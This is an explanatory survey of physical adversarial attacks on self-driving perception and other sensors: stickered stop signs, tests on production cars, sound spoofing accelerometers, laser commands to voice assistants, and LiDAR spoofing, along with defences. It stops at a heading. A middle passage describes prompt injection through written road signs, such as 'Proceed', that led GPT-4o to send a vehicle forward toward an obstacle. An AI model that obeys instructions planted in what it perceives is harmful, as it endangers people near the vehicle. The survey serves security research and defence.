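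Athalye and colleagues' method, Expectation Over Transformation, also averages the attacker's goal over many views, but a computer generates all of them, rendering the object at each step in new positions, under different lighting and with random errors in the printed colours. They found that a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the object. The same trade-off may help explain why RP2's stickers are so conspicuous.

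They criticised RP2 for needing many photographs of each object and for offering no clear way to handle three-dimensional shapes. Both points are fair. An image of a flat sign only has to be stretched or tilted to match a new viewpoint, whereas a different part of a turtle's shell comes into view. But photographs also capture effects that nobody thought to simulate, so RP2's mixture of real and synthetic views seems sensible for a road sign, which an attacker can easily photograph.

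Later researchers looked for ways to avoid calculating a new pattern for each object. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera. The dots affect every image the camera takes, so the attacker needs access to the camera but can leave the objects alone. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, adapted universal perturbations, single changes that each work on many different images, to traffic signs. With these, an attacker wouldn't have to calculate a separate pattern for every sign.

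### What the attacker has to know

RP2 is a white-box attack. Evtimov and colleagues suggested testing whether it would work in a black-box setting by computing stickers on a substitute network and checking whether they transfer, but did not try this. They made a separate set of art stickers for GTSRB-CNN, so their results show that the method worked on two networks but don't establish whether one set of stickers can fool both.

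The researchers trained both sign classifiers themselves because, they said, they knew of no publicly available classifier for American signs. A car maker's network might be trained on far more pictures and process them at a higher resolution, so the results on these two small classifiers are weak evidence of how it would respond.

The driving tests were also limited. The track was straight, nothing blocked the view of the sign, and the researchers did not vary the light systematically, although it ranged from indoor lamps to daylight. They did not ask passers-by whether the stickers looked suspicious. They assumed most people would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, but said that only a study with human subjects could confirm this.

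The way the researchers prepared the pictures helped the attack most. A classifier needs an image that already shows mainly the sign, so they cropped every photograph and video frame by hand to match the clean pictures they had given the algorithm. When they later repeated the art-sticker test with pseudo-random crops that still contained most of the sign, LISA-CNN gave the intended wrong label in 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 60%.

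Even with the looser crops, LISA-CNN gave the stop sign a wrong label in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN did so in all of them. Any wrong label is dangerous, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for another sign may not stop. But the crops were made by someone who already knew where the sign was. A car has to find the sign itself, usually with a detector, and researchers soon disagreed about whether the stickers could fool a detector.

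## Do altered signs fool the systems in real cars?

Three months after the first version of the RP2 paper appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois ran the photographs and videos that Evtimov and colleagues had published through two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reports that both detectors found the stop sign in every altered example pictured in the RP2 paper. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

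### Why a detector is harder to fool

Lu and colleagues thought that the close cropping in the RP2 tests explained why the stickers had seemed to work from so many positions. Photographs of a sign taken from 10 feet and 40 feet look much the same once both are cropped to the edges of the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, although the distant one has less detail. A sign photographed from the side looks narrower, but cropping and resizing undo much of that too. The classifier may therefore have received nearly the same picture every time.

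A detector draws its own, usually inexact, box around each object. The sign may be off-center in one box and partly cut off in the next, so a perturbation has to work wherever it lands. Detectors also seem to use the surroundings, since YOLO's detection rate for ordinary stop signs fell from 30% to 11% when Lu and colleagues cropped the signs out of street photographs for their earlier experiments.

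They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune. Evtimov and colleagues had designed their stickers to fool classifiers, so the test showed only that those stickers did not also fool detectors. Stickers designed to fool a detector might work better.

### Making a sign disappear

The following year, the Michigan and Washington researchers tried this in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), adapting RP2 to attack YOLO v2. This detector divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and how likely that object is to be each of 80 kinds. To hide a stop sign, an attacker must suppress every box in which the detector might find it.

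The researchers therefore replaced the loss in the RP2 formula with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s\in S^2,\; b\in B} P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a scene containing the altered sign, $y$ is the label "stop sign", $s$ is a cell and $b$ is a box. $P$ extracts the probability of $y$ in that box from the detector's output $f_\theta(x)$. The search lowers the highest probability among the boxes, switching to another box whenever that one becomes the highest. Once the highest probability is below the detector's threshold, the detector reports no stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues called this a disappearance attack.

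In their first attempts, the perturbation failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random at each step of the search. They also replaced the formula's penalty on the size of the change with one on its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A strip of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. The penalty therefore favours smooth patches over speckle, which a camera can't pick up from a distance.

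The researchers filmed each sign starting from 30 feet away and stopped when it left the frame. They then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to see whether perturbations calculated on YOLO v2 would transfer.

| Detector | Change to the stop sign | Frames with no stop sign detected, indoors | Frames with no stop sign detected, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
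| YOLO v2 | Two stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

A printed pattern could thus hide a sign from a detector at changing distances, which Lu and colleagues had doubted. But they had also expected varied conditions to disrupt such patterns, and the poster lost more than half its effect on Faster R-CNN outdoors. The figures may also overstate the attack's success, because the tables don't show how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign. Faster R-CNN reported only objects it detected with at least 80% confidence, so it might have missed an ordinary sign in some frames too.

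Eykholt and colleagues also tried the reverse, a creation attack, in which stickers make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. The process of designing the stickers first raises the detector's confidence that a box contains some object, then the probability that the object is a stop sign. With several stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had spent far less time on this attack.

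They had tested only the detector, not the rest of a car's software. As in the RP2 tests, they assumed that a car would act on the detector's result in the majority of frames. Later tests on production cars showed that many do not.

### Tests on production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, tested altered speed-limit signs on one commercial car at a test track in the Negev desert (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). They could not inspect the car's system, so they used their own neural network to generate about 1,500 signs. They then showed these to a camera on a television screen and used a different network to find the ones most likely to fool the car's system too. About 100 passed, and they printed some of them.

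About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed a strict selection, so an attacker with a single untested design should expect a much lower success rate. Some signs unexpectedly froze the sign-recognition system for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues also counted as a success. They counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it.

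A broader test came from the University of California, Irvine, where the Michigan alumnus Qi Alfred Chen leads a group. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars of the 2023 and 2024 model years, from leading brands in the United States, to test whether published attacks could stop a car from recognising a sign at all. They chose three attacks that had already transferred between detectors: the 2018 version of RP2 and two later methods called SIB and FTE.

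One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. The researchers calculated each of the three attacks on two detectors of their own. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector, and they drove past each altered sign three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign on every drive. In the other two, the attack succeeded on all three drives. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the attacks had not targeted.

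Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. RP2 worked there only when the researchers had calculated it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they had calculated it on YOLO v5. An attacker would have had no obvious way to know this in advance. A commercial system can evidently be easier to fool than an academic one, because RP2 hid the stop sign from this car every time, even though its stickers had transferred in only 18.9% of outdoor frames in 2018.

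Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks because the inventors had not released their code. On the detectors the inventors had attacked, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones or better, so the failures probably weren't due to poor copies. The cars could not have relied on a map to detect the signs either, because the researchers had put them up temporarily on the roof of a car park.

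Three drives are too few to give a reliable rate for any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail in all three drives about one time in sixteen. The 84 failed drives together are much stronger evidence, although all took place in afternoon sun at 5 miles per hour. Wang and colleagues estimated that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They based this estimate on the sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumed that all of a brand's cars behave alike.

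### What the car remembers

Wang and colleagues found that the failures may stem from how the cars handle a sign after detecting it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position, which the researchers called spatial memorization.

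It makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car gets 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working each time. If the outcomes are independent, the attack works on all 20 occasions with probability

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

One detection is enough for the car to store the sign, so the sign stays hidden on only 12% of approaches. A fake sign also needs to be detected only once. Even if it has a 10% chance on each of 20 tries, it succeeds on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of approaches.

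Independence is a strong assumption. The light and the printed pattern hardly change during one approach, so neighbouring attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If all 20 attempts in an approach had the same outcome, the hiding attack would work on 90% of approaches and the fake sign on only 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones that assume independence.

Wang and colleagues built the same reasoning into two scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for "appearing" attacks, which fake a sign:

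$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{HA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\quad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{\mathrm{AA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The distance $d$ is how far away the detector first finds an ordinary sign. The researchers divide it into $n$ equal stretches and measure $f^{\,i}$, the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. The car's speed is $v$, and $t$ is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of chances to memorise the sign within one stretch.

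For example, with a detection distance of 30 metres, a speed of 10 metres per second, a memorising time of half a second and two stretches, the exponent is 30 / (2 × 10 × 0.5) = 3. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames in the far stretch and 50% in the near one, the average is 70%, but SysHA is 0.9³ × 0.5³, or about 9%. A fake sign with the same two rates has a SysAA of more than 99.9%.

This correction changed the older scores considerably. The rebuilt RP2 attack hid a stop sign from the detector it targeted in 56.8% of frames on average, but its SysHA was only 6.6%. It worked in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where a car would have detected the sign and remembered it. SIB's hiding attack had a SysHA of 45.1%, and its fake-sign attack had a SysAA of 87.6%.

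These scores are rough because Wang and colleagues did not know the shortest time a car needs to memorise a sign. They had shown that one second was enough, and they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. A shorter time gives the car more chances to memorise the sign, which lowers the score for hiding it.

Spatial memorization also can't explain all the rooftop results. The one car without it recognised the stop sign despite all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled did have it. Whether the perturbation transferred to the car's own detector probably mattered more in those cases.

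### Fake signs on the road

If the reasoning about memory is right, showing real cars fake signs should work better than hiding real signs from them. Chen and other researchers have since tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertising but that detectors identify as road signs. They drove production cars from two leading brands past printed copies, ten times for each arrangement, and cleared the system's memory between drives. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign on 97% of drives.

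This fits the prediction, although the new pictures may simply transfer better than the older hiding attacks. A researcher in the back seat judged success by watching the cars' screens, so the test doesn't show that a car would brake. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where a fake stop sign made the virtual car stop in all ten runs.

The researchers also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought the fake contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find it odd.

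### Signs that the model can read

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. These models may help against stickers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test from that August with RP2-style strips on a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary networks, each given photographs from four distances, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. With the defence the paper proposes, they read it correctly in 12 of 16. The test did not involve a car or an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

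But a model that can read text may also follow instructions in it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) misled driving models with signs in plain words, such as "Proceed". The attack is black-box, but it assumes the attacker knows the developers' standing instructions to the model. The attacker uses a search to choose the sign's wording and appearance, and appearance can matter as much as wording. In one scene with pedestrians crossing the street, a model followed a "Proceed" sign only after the sign's colours were changed.

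They tested DriveLM, a system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about a scene before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, their signs produced the command they wanted in 81.8% of pictures. The signs worked equally well on pictures that the search had not used. Signs in Chinese and Spanish could also mislead the model, so an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders read.

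Burbano and colleagues then tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle while another robot blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the vehicle to go ahead in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the robot in front and 92.5% with one at the side. InternVL, a smaller model with published weights, was wrong in 17.4% of cases without a sign, 54.3% with one in front and 42.1% with one at the side. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, but still instructed it to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

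Unlike the networks that misread the stickered stop signs, the model read the words correctly but wrongly treated them as authoritative. These results come from general-purpose models on a laboratory robot, and GPT-4o is now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about the models a car maker would use today.

Besides causing wrong commands, an attack could delay a robot's response. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. Measuring the harm is harder than counting wrong answers, because each movement of a car changes the next picture its model receives. *ReasonBreak* (2026) therefore let attacked driving models keep driving and recorded what happened. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, often left the road even without an attack, so it was hard to tell how much harm the attack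 added.

Telling a model to ignore all writing would be unsafe, because it must still obey real road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two tests on edited street photographs. In one, a model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard said "TURN RIGHT". In the other, it drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. With the proposed defence, which checks written words against the rest of the scene, the model stopped at the closed road. None of these written-sign tests involved a production car.

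## How can light or sound make a machine's sensors report false things?

Kevin Fu, Z. Morley Mao and their colleagues at Michigan studied attacks that make the sensor itself report false things. When someone puts stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, the camera records the sign and the stickers accurately, and the network that interprets the picture makes the mistake.

A sensor turns a physical input, such as air pressure or light, into a voltage and then into a number. Software can check the cryptographic signature on a digital message, but a sound wave or a flash of light has no signature to check. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one as a process that "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". If an attacker reproduces the signal a sensor expects,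 the sensor produces the same number as it would for a genuine signal.

The false signal can be of a different kind from the one the sensor is designed to detect. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish such signals, like laser light reaching a microphone, from signals of the right kind but outside the intended range, like ultrasound reaching a microphone. Michigan's attacks on LiDAR use pulses of laser light, which the sensor is designed to detect, while its attacks on accelerometers and microphones use a different kind of signal and depend on side effects that the manufacturers did not intend.

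### Sound that registers as movement

Phones use an accelerometer to detect their orientation, and fitness bands use one to count steps. The common type contains a tiny weight on springs. When the device speeds up or slows down, the weight shifts, and the size of the shift gives the acceleration. Sound waves also push on the weight. Researchers already knew that sound could disable motion sensors, and Fu's group asked whether an attacker could use sound to control what the sensor reports.

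Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), modelled the reading as the sum of true and false acceleration:

$$\hat s(t)=s(t)+A_1A_0\cos(2\pi F_a t+\phi)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the true acceleration at time $t$, and the second term comes from a steady tone with frequency $F_a$, amplitude $A_0$ and phase $\phi$ (where in its cycle the wave starts). $A_1$ measures how strongly the sound moves the weight. It is largest at the resonant frequency, where each sound wave adds to the effect of the one before, as well-timed pushes do on a swing.

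An ideal sensor could filter out the tone, because the tone vibrates far faster than a person or a car moves. Trippel and colleagues found two flaws in real sensors that let it through.

The first is a filter that lets part of the vibration pass. The sensor then reads the voltage at fixed intervals, say 100 times a second. If the tone completes 3,000 cycles a second, the weight swings exactly 30 times between readings, and every reading catches it at the same point in its swing. In the formula, with a whole number $N$ of cycles between readings, the false part of reading number $k$ is

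$$A_1A_0\cos(2\pi Nk+\phi)=A_1A_0\cos\phi$$

This is the same for every $k$, so a rapid vibration looks like a steady push. The attacker can vary the apparent push by varying the tone.

The second flaw is in the amplifier, which handles the signal before the filter does. Suppose the tone makes the signal swing between −4 and +4, but the amplifier cuts off everything above +2. The average then drops from zero to a negative value. The filter removes the vibration but leaves the shifted average, which again looks like a steady acceleration.

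Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 15 had the first flaw and 13 had the second. The first flaw let the researchers control the output of digital sensors for only a second or two, because the sensors did not take readings at perfectly regular intervals. The second let them keep control indefinitely. They showed this by making sensors trace the letters "WALNUT" on a graph of acceleration.

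The researchers also tested complete devices. A music file playing on a phone's own speaker controlled a toy car by disturbing the phone's accelerometer, which an app was using to drive the car. A tone from a cheap speaker made a fitness band record 2,100 steps in 40 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves*.

The threat model assumes an attacker who can play sound near the victim's device, or trick its owner into playing it, and who has studied an identical device beforehand. The second assumption seems fair, since both units of every model behaved alike. The need to be near the device is a bigger obstacle, because in the sensor tests the speaker hung 10 centimetres away and played at close to full volume. Patrick McDaniel, a security researcher then at Pennsylvania State University, told IEEE Spectrum that the flaw would not keep him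 awake at night, although he thought it a serious problem that devices rely on their sensors without checking them. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an alert about the findings.

Cars use accelerometers to decide when to inflate airbags, but of the five models that Trippel and colleagues listed simply as automotive, three did not respond to sound at all. The other two reported false accelerations of at most 0.15 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, compared with up to 7.9 g in other models. Tu, Lin and colleagues later noted in *Injected and Delivered* (2018) that earlier work had ignored drift in the timing of a sensor's readings, and that few attacks had effectively controlled motion sensors inside real systems. They then developed methods that took the drift into account.

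### Light that registers as sound

The microphones in phones and smart speakers have a thin membrane that moves with the air pressure and a chip that turns the movement into a voltage. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that these microphones also respond to light. If a laser beam's brightness varies in the same pattern as a sound wave, the microphone produces the same voltage as it would for the sound. Takeshi Sugawara works at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, and the other researchers, including Fu, were at Michigan.

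To find the cause, they opened a microphone and lit its parts one at a time. The strongest signal came from the chip, where light can create a small electric current. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, that signal disappeared, but light on the membrane still produced one. They concluded that there was a second effect, and suspected that the light was making the membrane vibrate.

They then sent spoken commands by laser to 17 products, including smart speakers, phones and a thermostat. They counted an attack as successful only if the device correctly recognised each of four commands three times in a row. With a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's, the attack succeeded on two smart speakers at 110 metres, the length of the corridor. With a beam twelve times as strong, it succeeded on most of the speakers at 50 metres, the length of a second corridor, but on the phones only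 at 5 to 10 metres.

The attack stopped working quite suddenly as the distance grew. One small speaker recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed a laser from a bell tower at a speaker on a fourth-floor window sill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, in wind strong enough to shake the beam. They aimed by hand with a telescope and worked at night for safety.

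The attacker in this study needs a clear view of the microphone and a device of the same model to examine in advance, but doesn't need access to the victim's device or knowledge of its speech-recognition model. The attack doesn't need precise timing, because the microphone is always on. The victim might notice the device's lights, its spoken reply or the laser spot, although the attack also worked with an invisible infrared beam at about 30 centimetres.

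What an attacker could do with a command depended on how the device checked it. The smart speakers would unlock a door in response to an unfamiliar voice. The phones checked for the owner's voice, but only in the words that wake the assistant, and a synthetic voice could pass. One smart lock required a spoken code but allowed unlimited wrong guesses. Each device also had several microphones and acted on a command that reached only one of them. Sugawara and colleagues informed the manufacturers and agreed on a publication date with them.

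### How a car turns laser pulses into obstacles

A LiDAR sends out a pulse of infrared laser light and times the echo. Light travels at a known speed $c$, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after time $t$ gives the distance

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

The calculation divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from a wall 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The sensor repeats this measurement at many angles, usually by spinning, to build a cloud of points around the car.

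Many LiDARs fire in a fixed, repeating order. An attacker's device can detect one pulse, predict when the next ones will leave and send light timed to arrive as an echo would. If the false echo arrives 10 nanoseconds earlier, the false point appears 1.5 metres closer to the car. Researchers elsewhere had already placed false points behind and in front of the attacking device. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists several newer LiDARs that vary their timing, which makes their pulses harder to predict.

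A few false points are not yet an obstacle, because a driving system has to interpret them first. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, examined how Apollo does this. Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese technology company Baidu. It works in three stages:

1. **Cells.** Apollo uses a detailed map to discard points that are not on the road. It divides the surroundings, seen from above, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes each cell by eight numbers, such as how many points it contains and their average and maximum height.
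2. **Network.** A neural network takes in the grid and estimates, for each cell, how likely it is to be part of an obstacle, how confident the detection is, where the obstacle's centre lies and what sort of object it may be.
3. **Clustering.** Apollo keeps the cells whose obstacle probability is above 0.5 and joins related cells into clusters. It drops clusters with very low confidence, draws a box around each of the others and tracks the boxes over time.

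### A car that is not there

Cao and colleagues wanted Apollo to detect a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car, close enough to force an immediate reaction. They assumed the attacker fires from the roadside or a nearby vehicle, aims using a camera that tracks the target, and has white-box access to Apollo's network and the rest of its perception software.

The researchers first tested spoofing on a real LiDAR indoors. They produced about 100 false points within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees, and about 60 of these were stable. They then added the false points to LiDAR data that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo on the modified data.

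Simply injecting points never made Apollo report a false obstacle. The researchers replayed their own recordings and those of an earlier team, placed the points in 100 different directions around the car, and tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. A real car a few metres away fills a much wider angle and returns far more points.

They therefore looked for the arrangement of a few points that would have the greatest effect on the network, as the designers of the road-sign stickers had done with a few patches of colour. A spoofer can only do what its laser and timing allow, and Cao and colleagues reduced this to three operations on a recorded set of false points. The attacker can turn the whole set around the sensor by an angle $\theta$, move it nearer or farther by a distance $\tau$, and stretch its height by a factor $s_h$. A point at $(x,y,z)$ then moves to

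$$x'=x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta+\tau,\qquad y'=x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta,\qquad z'=s_hz$$

They also had to calculate how the false points would change the values Apollo computes for each cell. Suppose a cell has three genuine points with an average height of 0.2 metres, and two false points are added at 1.2 metres. The count becomes 5, the average height becomes (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.2) / 5 = 0.6 metres, and the maximum height becomes 1.2 metres if no genuine point is higher. Writing all this as formulas let them compute gradients from the network's output back to the three operations.

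The search then minimises

$$\sum_{\text{cells}}\big(1-\text{confidence}\times\text{obstacle probability}\big)\,w$$

The weight $w$ is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle and shrinks with distance from that spot. A cell with a confidence of 0.8 and an obstacle probability of 0.9 adds 0.28 times its weight, while a cell with a confidence of 0.1 and an obstacle probability of 0.2 adds 0.98 times its weight. Lowering the sum raises confidence and obstacle probability, the two quantities that Apollo checks when it clusters cells.

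Ordinary optimisation worked badly because, as the false points turned and moved, the sum changed erratically over short distances and hardly at all over long ones. The search got stuck in the nearest dip if it took small steps and went in the wrong direction if it took large ones. Cao and colleagues solved this with global sampling: they started the search from a grid of many angles and distances and refined each one.

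In their introduction, they report a success rate of 30% for optimisation alone and about 75% for optimisation combined with sampling. In their detailed results, the rates averaged over attacks of different strengths were 18.9% and 43.3%. The combined method reached about 75% only with 60 false points, the most they could inject reliably.

A few false points could pass for a vehicle because Apollo flattens the point cloud into cells and can then no longer separate those points from genuine reflections off the road beneath them. In one successful attack, the researchers injected 20 points and Apollo reported an obstacle made of 283. Apollo classified the false obstacle as a vehicle every time, although the researchers had not aimed for that.

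The scene around a moving car changes slightly from moment to moment, so the researchers also reused each successful set of false points on the next 15 scans, about a second and a half of driving. With 60 points, the attack still worked more than 75% of the time on average. It also worked despite the small errors their equipment made in placing the points.

They then fed the altered data to Apollo's simulator in two scenarios. In the first, a false obstacle appeared in front of a moving car, which slowed from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. In the second, the car was waiting at a red light and did not move after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs 15 metres to do so, and the false one was much closer.

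The simulator didn't model physics, so the virtual car did whatever Apollo planned. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second takes a deceleration of about 1.2 g, more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. The result shows that Apollo decided to brake as hard as possible, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the passengers. Nobody aimed a laser at a moving car either, and Cao and colleagues said that only road tests could show whether the aiming was feasible.

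### Making a real obstacle vanish

Three years later, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), a team from Michigan, the University of Florida and the University of Electro-Communications, reversed the attack in *You Can't See Me*. They removed real obstacles from the point cloud by exploiting two normal behaviors of LiDAR systems.

A LiDAR often receives several echoes of one pulse and by default keeps the strongest. The sensor and the driving software also discard points very close to the sensor, because measurements there are unreliable and many of the points come from the car's own roof.

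Suppose a pedestrian is crossing 10 metres ahead. The attacker sends back a strong false echo that seems to come from just in front of the sensor. The sensor keeps this echo and ignores the weaker one from the pedestrian. The filter then discards the false point for being too close, leaving no points in that direction. Setting the sensor to record two echoes did not help, because the false echo drowned out the real one.

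This attack requires much less knowledge than the one from 2019. The attacker doesn't need to place points in a calculated pattern or know anything about the network, since the network never receives the missing points. But the attacker must know the type of LiDAR and its firing order, synchronize with it, and shine enough light into it. It also helps to know which family of driving software the car uses, because this affects how close a point must be for the filter to discard it.

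With improved equipment, Cao and colleagues could remove every point within an angle of 45 degrees. At distance $d$, an angle $\Delta\theta$ covers a width of

$$2d\sin(\Delta\theta/2)$$

Five metres from the sensor, the 8 degrees of the earlier study cover about 0.7 metres and 45 degrees cover about 3.8 metres, roughly twice the width of a car. A much smaller gap can hide many obstacles. When the researchers deleted points from recorded street scenes, Apollo lost track of pedestrians once the gap reached 3 degrees and of vehicles once it reached 15 degrees. Detection also became much worse in three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera.

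But they measured the 45 degrees indoors, with the attacking device 2.5 metres from the sensor. Outdoors, they tested distances of up to 10 metres and could remove fewer points as the distance grew. They could also remove fewer by day than at night, perhaps because sunlight contains the same infrared light. In one outdoor test, they put the LiDAR on a stationary car and had a person walk past 4 metres in front of it. All of the person's points disappeared while the person was inside the attacked region.

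For moving targets, the team built a camera-based system that found the LiDAR and aimed the laser at it. The 2019 study had only assumed that this could be done. They drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away. The attack had a 92.7% success rate at removing at least 90% of the cone's points, and an 83.6% success rate at removing all of them. The rates were slightly higher for a small robot moving at 0.1 m/s. Imprecise aiming caused most of the failures.

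Collisions occurred only in simulation, where a virtual car running Apollo accelerated towards 32 km/h and hit pedestrians and stationary vehicles, even when the attack hid them for only 40% of the journey. The simulation assumed that every point in the attacked region vanished. When an obstacle reappears, a car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. With a firm deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is about 8 metres at 32 km/h. At the 5 km/h of the real test it is about 20 centimetres, so a car could still stop if the obstacle reappeared just before impact. To cause the simulated crashes, an attacker would have to keep the laser on a sensor that was moving much faster and was farther away. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that this would take more precise aiming and better optics than they had.

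## Do more sensors, shared data or consistency checks protect self-driving cars?

The 2019 attack made Apollo detect a car from about 60 false points, although a real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explained why so few points were enough, and used that explanation to build a more general attack and then a defence against it.

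### Cars that laser light passes through

A real car returns few points if it is far away or mostly hidden. A detector has to recognise such cars, but it should not report a car when the same few points appear just in front of the sensor with nothing in between. The researchers tested three detectors of different designs, including Apollo's. They took the points of 200 cars from recorded street scenes, 100 partly hidden and 100 more than 30 metres away, and moved each car's points to an empty spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. All three detectors reported a car every time, with almost unchanged confidence.

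An attacker can copy the lidar points of a half-hidden car without knowing anything about the detector. With more than 60 false points, this black-box attack succeeded over 80% of the time against each of the three detectors. By contrast, 20 patterns made for Apollo with the white-box method of 2019 all failed against the other two. Nearly all these tests were digital. The team produced only two finely controlled patterns with a real laser, in the laboratory, and added them to the recorded scenes. These two patterns succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on the detector.

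The defence, CARLO, relies on the fact that laser light does not pass through a solid car. When the detector draws a box around a supposed car, CARLO calculates

$$g=\frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the direction of the box}}$$

Suppose there are 200 points in that direction. If 10 of them lie behind the box, $g$ is 5% and the car is probably real. If 140 lie behind it, $g$ is 70%, so most of the light went straight through the box. When $g$ is inconclusive, CARLO divides the box into small cells and measures how much of its volume the light crossed without hitting anything. This is more accurate but takes about 100 milliseconds per car instead of 5.

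CARLO cut the average success rate of the black-box attack from about 80% to 5.5%. It also rejected a few real cars, all at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues then redesigned the detector by adding a second network. This network examines the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, where it is easier to see which objects hide others, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The main detector receives these scores along with the points. The new design lowered the attack's success rate to 2.3% but was slightly less accurate at detecting ordinary cars. Adversarial training helped much less. It reduced the success rate on one detector from 83.6% to 70.1% and made that detector much worse at finding partly hidden cars.

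Adaptive attacks on both defences failed, but these attacks could only rotate or shift a set of false points as a whole. Both defences also assume that an attacker cannot inject many points. The team tested up to 200 and warned that about 1,500 well-placed points might be indistinguishable from a real car. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 attack that could control about 7,000. CARLO also checks only objects that the detector has found, so it cannot detect a pedestrian whose points an attacker has removed.

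### An object that camera and LiDAR both miss

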